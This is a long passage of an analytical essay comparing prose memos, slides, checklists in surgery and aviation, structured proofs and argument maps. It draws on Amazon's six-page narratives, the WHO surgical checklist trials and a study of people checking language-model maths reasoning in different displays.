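The S-Team met every Tuesday for about four hours, and teams used slides to report on their progress towards company goals. Colin Bryar, then Bezos's technical adviser, managed the agenda. Commoncog's *Working Backwards* quotes a book about Amazon that Bryar later wrote with Bill Carr, another former executive, in which they call these meetings "frustrating, inefficient, and error prone". Sometime in 2004, Bezos and Bryar read Tufte's essay on PowerPoint during a business flight. Tufte recommended an executive order telling everyone to use Word from now on, and Bezos issued one.

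In *Edward Tufte presentation method caused Jeff Bezos, Amazon, AWS to throw out PowerPoint* (2022), Tufte takes credit for the change. Bryar largely supports this and adds that Tufte had spoken at Amazon a couple of times. But in the podcast interview *Amazon Narratives* (Bryar, Carr and Chokshi, 2021), Bryar says he and his colleagues were already looking for other ways to run meetings, and that Bezos made up his mind after a particularly painful one.

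Amazon didn't adopt all of Tufte's advice. Rekhi notes in *The Power of Amazon's Written Narratives* that Tufte wanted handouts that combined words, numbers, graphs and images. Jesse Freeman, a former employee whom Commoncog quotes, says the six pages should contain no graphics, though Carr mentions tables of financial results.

### From draft to decision

The procedure has five steps:

1. The team drafts the memo, rewrites it, asks colleagues to improve it, leaves it for a couple of days and edits it again. In Amazon's *To our shareowners*, the letter to shareholders for 2017, Bezos says a great memo probably takes a week or more. By tradition, the authors leave their names off.
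2. They cut the main text to six pages. The limit was four at first, but six turned out to suit an hour's meeting. Supporting data goes into an appendix that nobody has to read. Freeman has written "six-pagers" that ran to over 40 pages this way.
3. At the start of the meeting, everyone reads in silence for about 20 minutes and writes down questions.
4. The group spends the other 40 minutes on those questions, going through the memo page by page or round the room person by person. The presenter doesn't summarise the memo first.
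5. The group approves the proposal, rejects it or debates it further. Carr suggests ending the memo with a list of the decisions it asks for.

Teams proposing a new product must write a related document, an imaginary press release followed by answers to likely questions. Bryar and Carr say that teams often write ten or more drafts of it and meet senior leaders five or more times. The most senior people tend to speak last, so that they don't influence the others.

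### What made the memos work?

Bezos's order changed at least four things. Authors had to write full sentences, they spent longer revising the argument, everyone read the same text before speaking, and senior managers examined that text closely.

Bezos gave most of the credit to the writing. But Bryar says the first memos "were not good", and the book calls them "laughably poor" by later standards. They were already in prose, so prose alone did not produce the memos Amazon came to admire. The early memos may still have been better than the slides they replaced. Teams later had good examples to copy and a clearer idea of what senior managers expected.

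According to the 2017 letter, memos are often weak because their writers thought they could finish in a day or two. This suggests that revision matters a great deal, although careful teams may both revise more and reason better to begin with. Slides took time too, but Rekhi says much of it went on graphic design and rehearsal. A team that spent a week arguing about the content of its slides might also have improved its plan.

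Reading the whole text first can also prevent unnecessary interruptions. Anecdote (2018) quotes Bezos as saying that executives interrupt presentations, whereas someone with a question on page 2 of a memo may find the answer on page 4. Reading printed slides in advance could prevent some interruptions too, which is presumably why Robert Gates wanted them the night before.

Another factor is the attention of the people in charge. Bezos was usually among the last to finish reading, and told Bryar that he assumes each sentence is wrong until he can prove otherwise. Amazon also questions its staff closely without using prose. Trencseni (2022), in *Working Backwards*, notes that the company's weekly business review uses a deck full of graphs and tables, and managers have to explain unusual changes in their figures. The review tracks performance and doesn't consider new proposals, so it can't show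 that a deck would work as well as a memo for proposals.

Bryar and Carr credit the memos for Amazon's growth, along with its hiring process, its use of leaders who work on only one project, and its choice of what to measure. We can't tell from that growth which of the four mattered, because Amazon introduced them together and there is no otherwise identical company that kept using slides. Bezos's letter also mentions "billions of dollars' worth of failures," and a fair assessment would have to include the memos behind them.

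Carr says Amazon's executives are seven or eight times better informed about their company than executives elsewhere. He seems to base this on an estimate that a memo has seven to nine times as many words per page as a slide. Word count is a poor measure of how well a memo informs its readers, because six pages of platitudes could have just as many words.

A long-serving employee told Coulter that they had changed position countless times while writing a memo (*Writing Crystalized Thinking At Amazon. Is AI Muddying It?*, 2026). Nobody else had read or questioned the memo at that point, so drafting it must have helped, whether because of the sentences or the time it took. This fits Garner and Alley's finding that the structure of slides can affect how well presenters understand their own content. But the employee was not comparing memos with carefully prepared slides.

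### A gap in good prose

In an interview with Fortune (2012), Bezos said there was no way to write a six-page narrative memo "and not have clear thinking". Fortune (2013) printed the objection that a lot of persuasive business writing consists of abstract ideas strung together in grammatical sentences. Bezos later conceded in a letter that the quality of Amazon's memos "varies widely". Bryar once handed back a six-page memo because its writers had covered up hard problems with platitudes.

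A false connection is harder to spot than a platitude. Suppose a furniture retailer's managers read this (the case is invented):

> Slow delivery is the most common complaint among customers who leave us. A second warehouse, in Leeds, would cut delivery times in the north from four days to two. It would therefore help us keep many of the customers we are losing.

The paragraph reads well, but it leaves out where the departing customers live, even though "therefore" makes it sound as if somebody has checked. If most of them live in the south, where an unreliable courier causes the delays, the new warehouse will keep hardly any of them.

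The same case as a list would be:

> - **Main complaint from departing customers:** slow delivery
> - **Leeds warehouse:** northern delivery in two days instead of four
> - **Recommendation:** open the Leeds warehouse

The list has the same gap, but readers have to connect the first and second items themselves, and some will ask where the complaints came from. In the memo, the author has already made the connection, and readers who don't know the subject may trust it, as Cozijn and colleagues suggested. Bezos's habit of assuming that each sentence is wrong offers some protection, but a less suspicious manager could be misled more easily by the memo than by the list.

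Defenders of memos can reply that the written "therefore" at least gives critics something definite to attack, because a manager can point to it and ask, "Which customers?" Metacast's *#321 Working with Jeff Bezos* quotes Bryar and Carr as saying that half-baked thinking was harder to disguise on the page than on slides. Truthdig's *The Everything Store*, a review of Brad Stone's book about Amazon, quotes one of Bezos's followers as saying about slides that it is "fantastically easy to hide between bullet points".

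Both sides can be right, depending on what the author does when the sentence is hard to write. The honest version of the retailer's memo might begin, "Of the 900 customers who left after complaining about slow delivery, 700 live in the north." To write that, the author has to look up the addresses. An author who only polishes the paragraph will make it more convincing without fixing the gap in its reasoning.

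### Costs and imitators

A good memo can take a week to write. If 15 people attend the meeting, the silent reading alone takes five hours of staff time. Carr admits that reading detailed memos for ten hours a day is "mentally exhausting". When he and Bryar took the method to other companies, writers typically began with about 25 pages of raw data and found it very hard to reduce them to six well-argued pages.

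Twenty minutes may also be too short. Shortform, a book-summary site, cites the software entrepreneurs Jason Fried and David Heinemeier Hansson, who think meetings with this kind of time limit produce knee-jerk reactions. The officers Hammes remembered took their papers home and slept on them. Amazon's managers have time set aside to read, but not to check a doubtful figure or realise the next morning that something is missing.

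The interviewer in Bryar and colleagues worried that memos simply reward the best writers instead of the best presenters. Bryar replied that the best thinkers write the best memos, and that some of the best he had read were by people whose first language wasn't English. Carr added that software engineers had written many of the good ones. But Bryar and Carr seem to judge people's thinking largely by their memos. If so, a good thinker who writes badly would look like a poor thinker. Bezos wrote in his letter that only one person on the team needs to write well, which is less helpful to someone working alone. But slides favor charismatic speakers, and it is easier to get help with writing a memo than with being charismatic.

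Former Amazon managers have taken the practice elsewhere. Adam Selipsky, who left in 2016 to run the software company Tableau, said he had "flagrantly ripped off" the narrative memo from Amazon, according to Macmillan. In *Working Backwards*, Clark describes a new executive from Amazon who asked everyone at Clark's company to write memos and read them silently in meetings, an idea "completely alien" to the staff. These accounts show that people who had used the method liked it, but not that it improved decisions at either company.

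Even advocates of Amazon's written memos sometimes use slides. In *Working Backwards*, a presentation to an industry conference, Bryar and Carr (2023) stated in a bullet point that narratives are unambiguous and bullet points are not. Fortune (2024) found that PowerPoint presentations "now pop up occasionally" at Amazon.

### When a model writes the memo

Coulter, who worked at Amazon for twelve years, spoke to more than fifteen current employees for her February 2026 article. Amazon was promoting its chatbot, Cedric, internally with the promise of "six-page narratives in seconds". A junior employee said that people got "grilled in every team meeting" about whether they were using AI. Another had a manager who wanted longer documents because he could have AI summarise them.

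Many of the employees thought the tools were poor, and one said Cedric had yet to give a single correct answer. Better models would fix much of that, but they would also make it harder to tell from the page whether anyone had thought about the plan. Terkowitz (2026) explains in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* that in October Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers to stress results over the choice of tools. The guideline is about engineers' jobs and doesn't settle who should write memos.

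Steve Huynh, an engineer who spent almost twenty years at Amazon, thinks the company's writing culture has already been damaged. In *On the Death of Amazon's Writing Culture*, Huynh (2026) retells a story from someone who attended a recent review. After half an hour of silent reading, a senior product manager began to discuss his own six-page memo, and within two minutes everyone could tell that he was seeing it for the first time. Nobody said so, because he was the most senior person in the room.

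The story is second-hand, and Huynh, who runs a coaching business for engineers, may hear more complaints than praise. But it suggests that the discussion part of the method still worked, because it exposed the author almost at once, which the memo apparently had not. The meeting failed because nobody was willing to act on what they had noticed, and a junior presenter would probably have had a harder time.

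Huynh's claim that writing a memo used to guarantee that its author had done the thinking is slightly too strong, since some memos contained platitudes, which Bryar sent back. Six coherent pages were good evidence of thought because they were hard to produce without it, but a model can now produce them from a few notes. Given the three bullets about the Leeds warehouse, it could easily return the flawed paragraph, including its "therefore". The clinic manager's five bullets fitted two opposite staffing plans, so a model would have to pick one or write something vague enough to cover both.

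A more capable model might instead generate a question about where the departing customers live. The plan would then be better than many that people write unaided. Managers who only want to know whether to build the warehouse might not care who spotted the problem. But if the complaints later shift to the south, a manager running the project who never worked out why the company chose Leeds may not realise that the reason no longer holds.

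AI drafting therefore removes the step that changed the mind of Coulter's long-serving employee, even if Amazon keeps the prose, the page limit and the silent reading. Amazon could test what drafting contributes by randomly assigning some teams to write their own memos and others to use a model, then asking both how their plans would change if a key assumption proved false. Readers can ask any presenter the same kind of question. In the warehouse meeting, they might ask what the company should do if half the departing customers live in the south.

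They can do so only if they have read the memo. A senior engineer told Huynh that he now tags some documents "AI;DR", for "AI; didn't read", because "if a model wrote it, a model can summarize it". A summary of the warehouse memo would probably keep the recommendation and drop the sentence a careful reader would have questioned.

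## Checklists in surgery and aviation

Surgeons and airline pilots rely on short checklists when a mistake can kill someone. In several studies, hospitals had fewer deaths or infections after adopting them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that lists make people careless. But a checklist contains actions to carry out or confirm, whereas 3M's plans and the Columbia slide contained claims.

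### Why actions are easier to list than claims

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, set out in full. The surgical team goes through them aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Three of the items, slightly reworded, are:

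> - Someone has marked the surgical site, or marking does not apply.
> - The patient has had antibiotics in the last 60 minutes, or does not need them.
> - The needle, sponge and instrument counts are complete.

The three checklist items don't depend on one another, unlike those in the clinic manager's list. A nurse can count the sponges without knowing anything about the antibiotics, and the count would mean the same without the other two items.

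A checklist's designer fixes the order of items where it matters, and the rest can be reordered without harm. Pilots have to switch on the hydraulic pumps before they check the hydraulic pressure, so the designer puts those items in that order. Degani and Wiener point out in *Cockpit Checklists* that checks of altimeters and lights can go wherever suits the layout of the cockpit.

Someone has also done the reasoning behind a checklist before anyone uses it. Researchers had already worked out that antibiotics shortly before an incision prevent infections, so the surgical team doesn't have to work it out during the operation. A board reading a business plan, however, has to decide for itself whether the items support the conclusion.

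A few of the surgical items are less simple. One applies only if the patient might lose more than half a litre of blood, and the checklist states that condition. In another, the surgeon tells the team about any critical or unexpected steps, how long the operation will take and how much blood the patient may lose. That item is meant to start a short conversation, so a tick alone is not enough.

### Two ways to use a checklist

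Degani and Wiener describe two checklist methods. In one, the "do-list", a pilot reads an item, carries it out and moves on to the next. If the pilot skips an item because of a radio call, no later step in the procedure will reveal the omission.

With the other method, "challenge-response", the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory. One of them then reads out each item, and the other looks at the control and answers. A setting stays wrong only if the pilots make a mistake in the setup and then miss it in the check. Suppose a pilot forgets one setting in 100 and overlooks one in ten of those when checking (these figures are invented). One setting in 1,000 will then be wrong at the end.

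That calculation holds only if the pilot really looks the second time. If he answers from his memory of what he meant to do, he will probably repeat the mistake, and the second step adds very little.

### The trial in eight hospitals

Haynes and colleagues introduced the surgical checklist in eight hospitals, including ones in Seattle, London and Manila and a district hospital in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths in hospital within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with a major complication from 11.0% to 7.0%. All eight hospitals had fewer complications, though in five of them the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

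The researchers also recorded six safety steps, such as counting the sponges and giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34.2% of patients before the checklist and 56.7% after it, so they were still missing at least one step for more than four patients in ten. The results for three of the hospitals, which the study identifies only by number, suggest that these steps don't explain everything:

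| Hospital | Patients who got all six steps, before and after | Patients with complications, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 94.1%, 94.2% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
| Site 4 | 67.1%, 63.7% | 7.5%, 5.5% |
| Site 5 | 0%, 0% | 21.4%, 5.5% |

Teams at Site 5 never completed all six steps for any patient, but the share of patients given antibiotics on time rose from 29.8% to 96.2%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. We would expect this if one item on the list, giving antibiotics on time, prevented infections.

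Site 1 is more puzzling because complications fell by two-fifths even though its staff were already doing nearly everything. The new introductions and briefings may have helped, since teams at every hospital had to pause for them, but the researchers could not measure how well teams carried them out. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew they were in a study. Complications fell just as clearly when no observer was in the room, which counts against the idea that they took more care only while being watched. But Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital only with its own past, so they could not rule out some other change as the cause.

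### Catheter infections in Michigan

Doctors in intensive care often put a tube called a central venous catheter into a large vein near the heart, and bacteria can get into the blood through the tube. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes a programme, mostly in Michigan, that promoted five precautions. Staff had to wash their hands, use full sterile coverings, clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid the groin if possible and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

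Pronovost and colleagues counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a catheter for one day). Across 103 intensive care units, the average rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero within three months, so at least half of the units then had no infections in a typical quarter. A follow-up study, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (Pronovost, Goeschel and Colantuoni, 2010), found that rates stayed low for another 18 months.

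The checklist was only one part of the programme. Hospitals also trained their staff, put the supplies on one cart, told teams their infection rates and had colleagues stop anyone who skipped a precaution, except in an emergency. A checklist alone could not have made up for missing supplies of chlorhexidine, an antiseptic. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included it in their catheter kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives, and six weeks later 56 hospitals stocked it.

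Pronovost and colleagues did not measure the effect of each part separately. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* calls it a myth that a "simple checklist" produced the result.

England's attempt to repeat it partly supports that view. *Explaining Matching Michigan* (Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues, 2013) reports that English units ended with 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, almost the same rate as Michigan's. But units still waiting to join the programme had improved just as fast as those already in it. Of the 17 participating units the researchers visited, one transformed its practices, five stepped up what they were already doing and 11 changed little.

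The list may still have been useful. The English health department had been promoting almost the same precautions since 2007, two years before the programme began, so the waiting units already had them. The comparison mainly tested whether the rest of the programme added anything. Dixon-Woods and colleagues also mention a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals that joined the Michigan programme improved faster than the general trend.

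### Emergencies in a simulator

The clearest evidence that a list itself can help comes from a mock operating room. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and Wong (2013) tested lists for emergencies such as cardiac arrest and massive bleeding. According to the fuller account by Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024), in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, 17 teams each handled a randomly chosen half of the emergencies with the lists and the other half from memory. Reviewers scored 47 essential steps from the videos.

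Teams missed 6% of the steps with the lists and 23% without them, and every team did better with them. The same people worked with and without the lists, so differences in skill between teams cannot explain the result. The study's main limits are that nobody's life was at risk and that the reviewers measured whether teams completed the steps, not whether patients would survive. Using the lists would therefore help patients only if the listed steps were the right ones.

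Lists suit these emergencies unusually well because experts agree on most of the steps, but doctors rarely see such a crisis and have to remember what to do under stress. Identifying the emergency takes more judgment, and a team that opens the wrong list may carefully do the wrong things. The set therefore included two lists for patients whose blood pressure or oxygen was falling for unknown reasons.

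Even in the simulator, some participants started with a checklist and stopped using it partway through. Others wanted to know who should read it aloud, and whether to use it immediately or only when they had run out of ideas.

### Ontario and the later studies

*Surgical checklists*, a 2013 article, called evaluations of the WHO list "overwhelmingly positive" but noted that some hospitals had implemented it badly. In a study published a year later, Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths or complications after the Ontario government made hospitals adopt surgical checklists. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that the study covered 109,341 patients before the change and 106,360 after, enough that the researchers would almost certainly have detected a fall as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

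Critics replied that Ontario's staff had not really used the lists. Lucian Leape, a leading researcher on patient safety, thought this was the most likely explanation. The hospitals' very high rates of use were self-reported, and someone can fill in a form without stopping to talk to the rest of the team.

Leape's explanation may well be right, but critics could offer it for any disappointing result. Testing it would have required observers to record what teams did in a sample of operations. If patients did no better even where teams used the list properly, the explanation would be wrong.

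Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. In the four hospitals in high-income countries that Haynes and colleagues studied, the death rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could be due to chance. So the Ontario result on deaths conflicts less with the original study than it appears to from the headline figures. The results on complications still conflict, because the complication rate in the high-income hospitals clearly fell, from 10.3% to 7.1%.

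Later research has not settled the matter. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 studies, found that checklists did not consistently reduce adverse events after surgery. One of those studies followed 45,591 patients in 28 European countries and found no clear relationship between checklist use and death rates within individual countries.

*Compliance with the World Health Organization’s surgical safety checklist* (2022) reported deaths in 23 of 135 Ethiopian cases in which staff used the checklist and in 13 of 30 in which they did not. The difference in wound infections could have been due to chance. Better-run hospitals are probably more likely to use checklists and to keep patients alive, so the checklist may not have caused the difference in deaths.

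None of the 13 studies in the 2024 review that describes the Ontario data assigned the checklist at random. Haynes and colleagues had ruled out randomizing individual operating rooms because staff move between them and would take the new habits along. Haugen and colleagues avoided this problem in two Norwegian hospitals by choosing at random when each department started using the checklist. Complications fell in their trial, which was published in 2015.

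### What pilots do with their lists

Degani and Wiener watched 42 airline crews on 72 flights without telling the crews exactly what they were studying. Their fuller report, *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (1990), describes pilots who touched the checklist card and then recited the items without picking it up. At night, some took the card out but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others called out several items at once and got several answers back.

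Some checklist omissions began with an interruption. In 1983, both engines of a Republic Airlines jet stopped at 35,000 feet, although its centre tank held plenty of fuel. The first officer had planned to pause partway through the climb checklist, and then a radio call came in. He later wrote that he might have left that tank's pumps off. The crew restarted the engines at about 12,000 feet.

Other omissions happened because the order of the list didn't match the order of the work. One crew in Denver reached the fuel item before anyone had fuelled the plane, put it off and finished the rest of the list. About ten minutes after take-off, they noticed they still didn't have the fuel. They reported that in about three-quarters of departures from Denver, the fuel was not on board when crews finished that checklist.

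A paper card has no way of showing which items the pilot has done. Degani and Wiener cite estimates from nuclear power plants that workers miss about one item in 100 on a list with nowhere to tick, and three in 1,000 on a list with tick boxes. The difference matters on long lists, and some aircraft had 76 items to check before the engines started. If each omission were independent, the chance of missing at least one item would be:

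1 − 0.99^76 ≈ 53% without tick boxes

1 − 0.997^76 ≈ 20% with them

Degani and Wiener therefore recommend breaking long checklists into shorter ones and putting the most critical items first, before anyone can interrupt. They also suggest repeating a few items that could each cause a crash if missed, but only a few, because crews may take a check less seriously if they know it will be repeated.

### When a completed list looks like care

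On Delta Flight 1141, the second officer read out "flaps", and the first officer replied "fifteen, fifteen, green light". This was the correct answer, but the crew had not extended the flaps, and the plane crashed just after take-off. Investigators found that the reply came less than a second after the call, which left little time to look.

Anyone who knew only the words of that exchange would have thought the crew had been careful. Nearly all the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed agreed that the replies often become automatic, and some called this "sing-song". Many had looked at a control in the wrong position and seen it as right, because it had been right on every previous flight. A pilot who gives a false answer for this reason believes it, so colleagues hear no hesitation or vagueness.

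The same problem arises when people read a completed form. A row of ticks looks identical whether a nurse counted the sponges or assumed that the count was fine. A checklist can be worse than a bulleted argument in this way, because the ticks can't reveal a missing sponge, while a careful reader can find the gap in the library's case for Sunday opening from the list alone.

Degani and Wiener's main remedy is to have pilots state what they see, such as "Altimeters 30.10", instead of "checked" or "set". This should help, but "fifteen, fifteen, green light" was already a specific answer, and pilots can easily recite even a precise reply if it is nearly always the same. The altimeter setting changes with the weather, so a pilot is more likely to have to look at the instrument. Degani and Wiener also suggest that pilots touch each control during the check.

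Boorman (2001) writes that Boeing designed its electronic checklist mainly to prevent the crew errors associated with paper. Unlike a paper checklist, a computer that senses the position of the flaps can detect when a pilot wrongly says they are out. But Flight 1141 had an automatic take-off warning too, and it failed.

None of these studies measured whether a completed checklist makes other people less careful. Researchers could test this in a simulator by hiding a sponge in a dummy patient and giving the next nurse either a completed form or an ordinary handover with the same wrong count. If nurses given the form were less likely to count again, the form would be hiding the error. They would also need to include cases with no error, as in the four-version test.

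### Lists of instructions for patients

Instructions for taking medicine resemble a checklist, though patients usually have to understand and remember them instead of ticking them off. Morrow, Leirer and Altieri (1995), in *List Formats Improve Medication Instructions for Older Adults*, found that lists worked better for older people than paragraphs did. This fits the later experiments with flyers and recipes, in which people remembered bulleted items better. An invented set of instructions shows why a list might help:

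> - Take one tablet at 8 a.m. and one at 8 p.m.
> - Take each tablet with food.
> - Do not drink alcohol.
> - If you miss a dose, take it when you remember, unless the next one is due within four hours.

A patient can look up the advice on alcohol without reading about missed doses. The last item is a full sentence because it contains a condition and an exception. Shortening it to "Missed dose: take when remembered" would make the list tidier but might lead someone to take two tablets close together.

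Lists can also make wrong instructions easier to follow, which is a risk. If the pharmacist had typed "two tablets" by mistake, a clear list might make the patient more likely to take the wrong dose. The finding that lists improve instructions doesn't show whether patients would be more or less likely to question the dose.

### When to use separate items

Together, the hospital and cockpit studies suggest some questions to ask before turning part of a document into a list:

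1. Can someone do or check each item without reading the others? Delete one and see whether the rest still mean the same. If they don't, the writer needs to show how the items depend on one another.
2. Is the order harmless, or has someone tested it against the way people do the work? The Denver crew's list failed here.
3. Has someone already worked out why each item belongs on the list, and does that reasoning apply to this case?
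4. Is forgetting a bigger danger than misjudging? A list helps a surgeon remember the antibiotics more than it helps her decide whether to operate.
5. Would the answer to each item look different if something were wrong? "Fuel: 9,400 kg" is better than "Fuel: checked".
6. Does someone have time to look, and the authority to stop the work if an item fails?

Answering no to any of the first four questions is a reason to write that part in connected sentences. If the answer to either of the last two is no, a list may be the right format, but people will probably complete it without checking anything.

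Many documents need both formats. Suppose a teacher sends the head this note on the morning of a school walk:

> - **Register:** 28 pupils, all present
> - **First-aid kit:** on the coach
> - **Inhalers:** four, in Mr Shah's bag
> - **Forecast:** gusts of 50 mph after 2 p.m.
> - **Route:** ridge path
> - **Decision:** go ahead

The register, the first-aid kit and the inhalers belong in a list because someone can check each one separately and the main danger is leaving one behind. The teacher should explain the forecast, the route and the decision in full sentences because they depend on each other. The wind matters only if the pupils are still on the ridge when it arrives. The teacher could write, "We can go ahead because we will be off the ridge by noon, but if the coach is more than an hour late, we will take the valley path." The head teacher can then ask whether an hour is the right limit.

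## Structured proofs and argument maps

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport has argued since the early 1990s that mathematicians should break their proofs into numbered steps, because prose hides mistakes. Almost every step of a proof depends on other steps, so each numbered step comes with a note of the earlier steps and facts it relies on, which most bullet points lack.

### A false proof in prose and in numbered steps

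Here is an invented proof that if 12 divides the square of a whole number n, it also divides n:

> Suppose 12 divides n². Since 12 = 3 × 4, both 3 and 4 divide n². A prime number that divides the square of a whole number also divides the number, so 3 and 4 divide n. They have no common factor, so 12 divides n.

Lamport (1993), in *How to Write a Proof*, recommends numbering each statement and giving it a proof of its own, which names whatever it uses. If that proof is too long for a line or two, the writer splits it into smaller steps, so that step 3.2 is the second step in the proof of step 3. Each sequence ends with "Q.E.D.", which stands for whatever the writer set out to prove in that sequence. In this format, the same proof looks like this:

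> **Theorem:** If 12 divides n², then 12 divides n.
>
> **Fact P:** If a prime number divides n², it divides n.
>
> 1. 3 and 4 both divide n². *Proof:* By the theorem's assumption, since 12 = 3 × 4.
> 2. 3 divides n. *Proof:* By step 1 and Fact P, since 3 is prime.
> 3. 4 divides n.
>    - 3.1. 4 divides n². *Proof:* By step 1.
>    - 3.2. 4 is prime. *Proof:* ???
>    - 3.3. Q.E.D. *Proof:* By 3.1, 3.2 and Fact P.
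> 4. Q.E.D. *Proof:* By steps 2 and 3, since 3 and 4 have no common factor.

The writer can't complete step 3.2, because 4 is not prime. The theorem is also false, because 12 divides 36, which is 6², but doesn't divide 6. In the prose, the writer makes the same mistake but applies the rule about primes to 3 and 4 together, so a reader may miss it.

A careless writer could leave out 3.2 and justify step 3 with "By step 1 and Fact P". Even that would help a reader, who could look up Fact P and find the word "prime".

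Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, rewrote a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus* as a structured proof. The theorem is that a function with a positive slope throughout an interval is increasing there. Spivak's proof begins by choosing two different points in the interval. Lamport made this step 1 and had to write "Proof: ???" under it, because Spivak's definition allows intervals with only one point, or none. The theorem is still true, since Spivak only needed to show what happens if there are two such points, but he left first-year students to work that out.

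Lamport's corrected version still had a gap. One step used a theorem about continuous functions, but he hadn't said why the function was continuous. He found the omission by imagining a curious child who asks "Why?" after every statement. So the format makes the writer give a reason for each step, but the reason can be incomplete.

### What Lamport found with his own proofs

In the early 1970s, Lamport was preparing a half-page proof from a well-known topology textbook for an introductory class. He had written five pages of explanation when he realised that the proof was wrong. About twenty years later he reread the proof and could not see anything wrong. He then began rewriting it as a structured proof and found the mistake within minutes.

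He and a colleague, Martín Abadi, also restructured proofs that Abadi had already written in the usual way for a joint paper. Almost every proof had serious mistakes, although the theorems were correct. In their next project, they repeatedly sketched a convincing proof on the blackboard, tried to write it out in steps and discovered that the result was false.

This is one practitioner's experience, and it doesn't separate the effect of the format from the effect of the extra work. Lamport first found the textbook's mistake by adding explanation, apparently in prose, years before he developed the format. Later, a mathematician looking for the same mistake missed it when he wrote a structured proof by hand, and found it only when he typed the proof up for Lamport, after hours of work. A fair comparison would have some mathematicians expand a proof in structured steps and others in equally detailed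 prose.

Lamport also says that about a third of published mathematics papers contain an incorrect proof or theorem. *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers* (Lamport, 2022) explains that this estimate comes from 84 reviews that one algebraist, George Bergman, wrote of papers in his field. Lamport judged that 28 of the reviews reported serious errors, and he admits that the data are meagre. They are a reason to worry about prose proofs, but they include no structured proofs for comparison.

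### Length and lost insight

Structured proofs are longer, mainly because they contain more detail. Even the short Spivak proof took about 40% more space. One referee called the style of a long structured proof "very tedious" and complained that it didn't distinguish the trivial steps from the surprising ones. A referee who later checked the same paper's proofs in detail found the structure very helpful. This fits Lamport's impression in 1993 that readers looking for errors liked his proofs much more than conventional ones, while readers who wanted to skim were less happy.

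His remedy is to put a short sketch of the main idea before the proof and, on a screen, to let readers hide the lower levels. Mathematicians have been slow to adopt this. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, he recalls that the audience for his updated talk was calmer than the one twenty years earlier but "still not ready to try".

Some mathematicians also object that structured proofs don't explain why a result is true. Lamport replies that prose proofs rarely do either, and says he can't recall any rational objection to his method. That is too dismissive, because understanding a result also helps readers catch errors. A reader who wonders what the theorem about 12 means for small numbers will soon try n = 6 and see that the theorem is false, without having to check the proof. If they instead work through forty steps in order, they may accept a bad one and never ask whether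 the result is plausible.

### Argument maps

An argument map does something similar for arguments outside mathematics. It is a tree diagram with the conclusion at the top and the claims for and against it underneath. Cullen, Fan and colleagues (*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, 2018) taught students a version in which a green bracket marked "because" holds a reason and a red one marked "however" holds an objection. Claims that support the conclusion only in combination share a bracket, and a dashed border marks a premise the author left unstated.

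The consultant's case for opening the library on Sundays would look roughly like this:

> **Sunday opening will increase total visits.**
>
> - **Because:**
>   - 80% of the Saturday visitors surveyed would use the library on a Sunday.
>   - *(Unstated)* They would still come on Saturdays.
>     - **However:** Nobody asked them whether they would.

The consultant's points about staffing and cost would need a separate map, because they support a different claim.

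Cullen and colleagues tested whether learning to draw such maps improves reasoning in general. Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students at Princeton took a 12-week seminar in which they mapped arguments from philosophy papers. Another 56 first-years served as a comparison group. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the semester. On average, the seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the comparison group answered 0.48 more.

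The seminar students started with slightly lower scores, which left them more room to improve. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated the seminar's advantage at about 1.5 questions. In a separate comparison, a grader who didn't know who wrote each essay scored 15 by seminar students and 44 by students in a philosophy lecture course. The seminar students' essays averaged 7.5 for understanding of the arguments, compared with 5.8 for the lecture students' essays.

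The university's enrolment rules prevented random assignment, though the researchers looked for comparison students among those who had wanted a place in the seminar but didn't get one. A larger problem is that the seminar students also spent more than five hours a week on problem sets and got individual feedback, while the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't tell how much the diagrams contributed. The study measured what students had learned by the end of the course, so it doesn't show whether people are more likely to spot the flaw in a bad argument when it is mapped than when it is written as a paragraph.

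### Finding errors in a language model's working

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, came closer to testing that. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two American universities and kept the results of 125. Each student checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to say which step was wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of four displays:

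- ordinary text, one step after another
- interactive text, with buttons for moving between steps
- lines of simplified computer code, each calculating a value from earlier ones
- a graph, with arrows from the numbers in the problem to the results calculated from them

| Display | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
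| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

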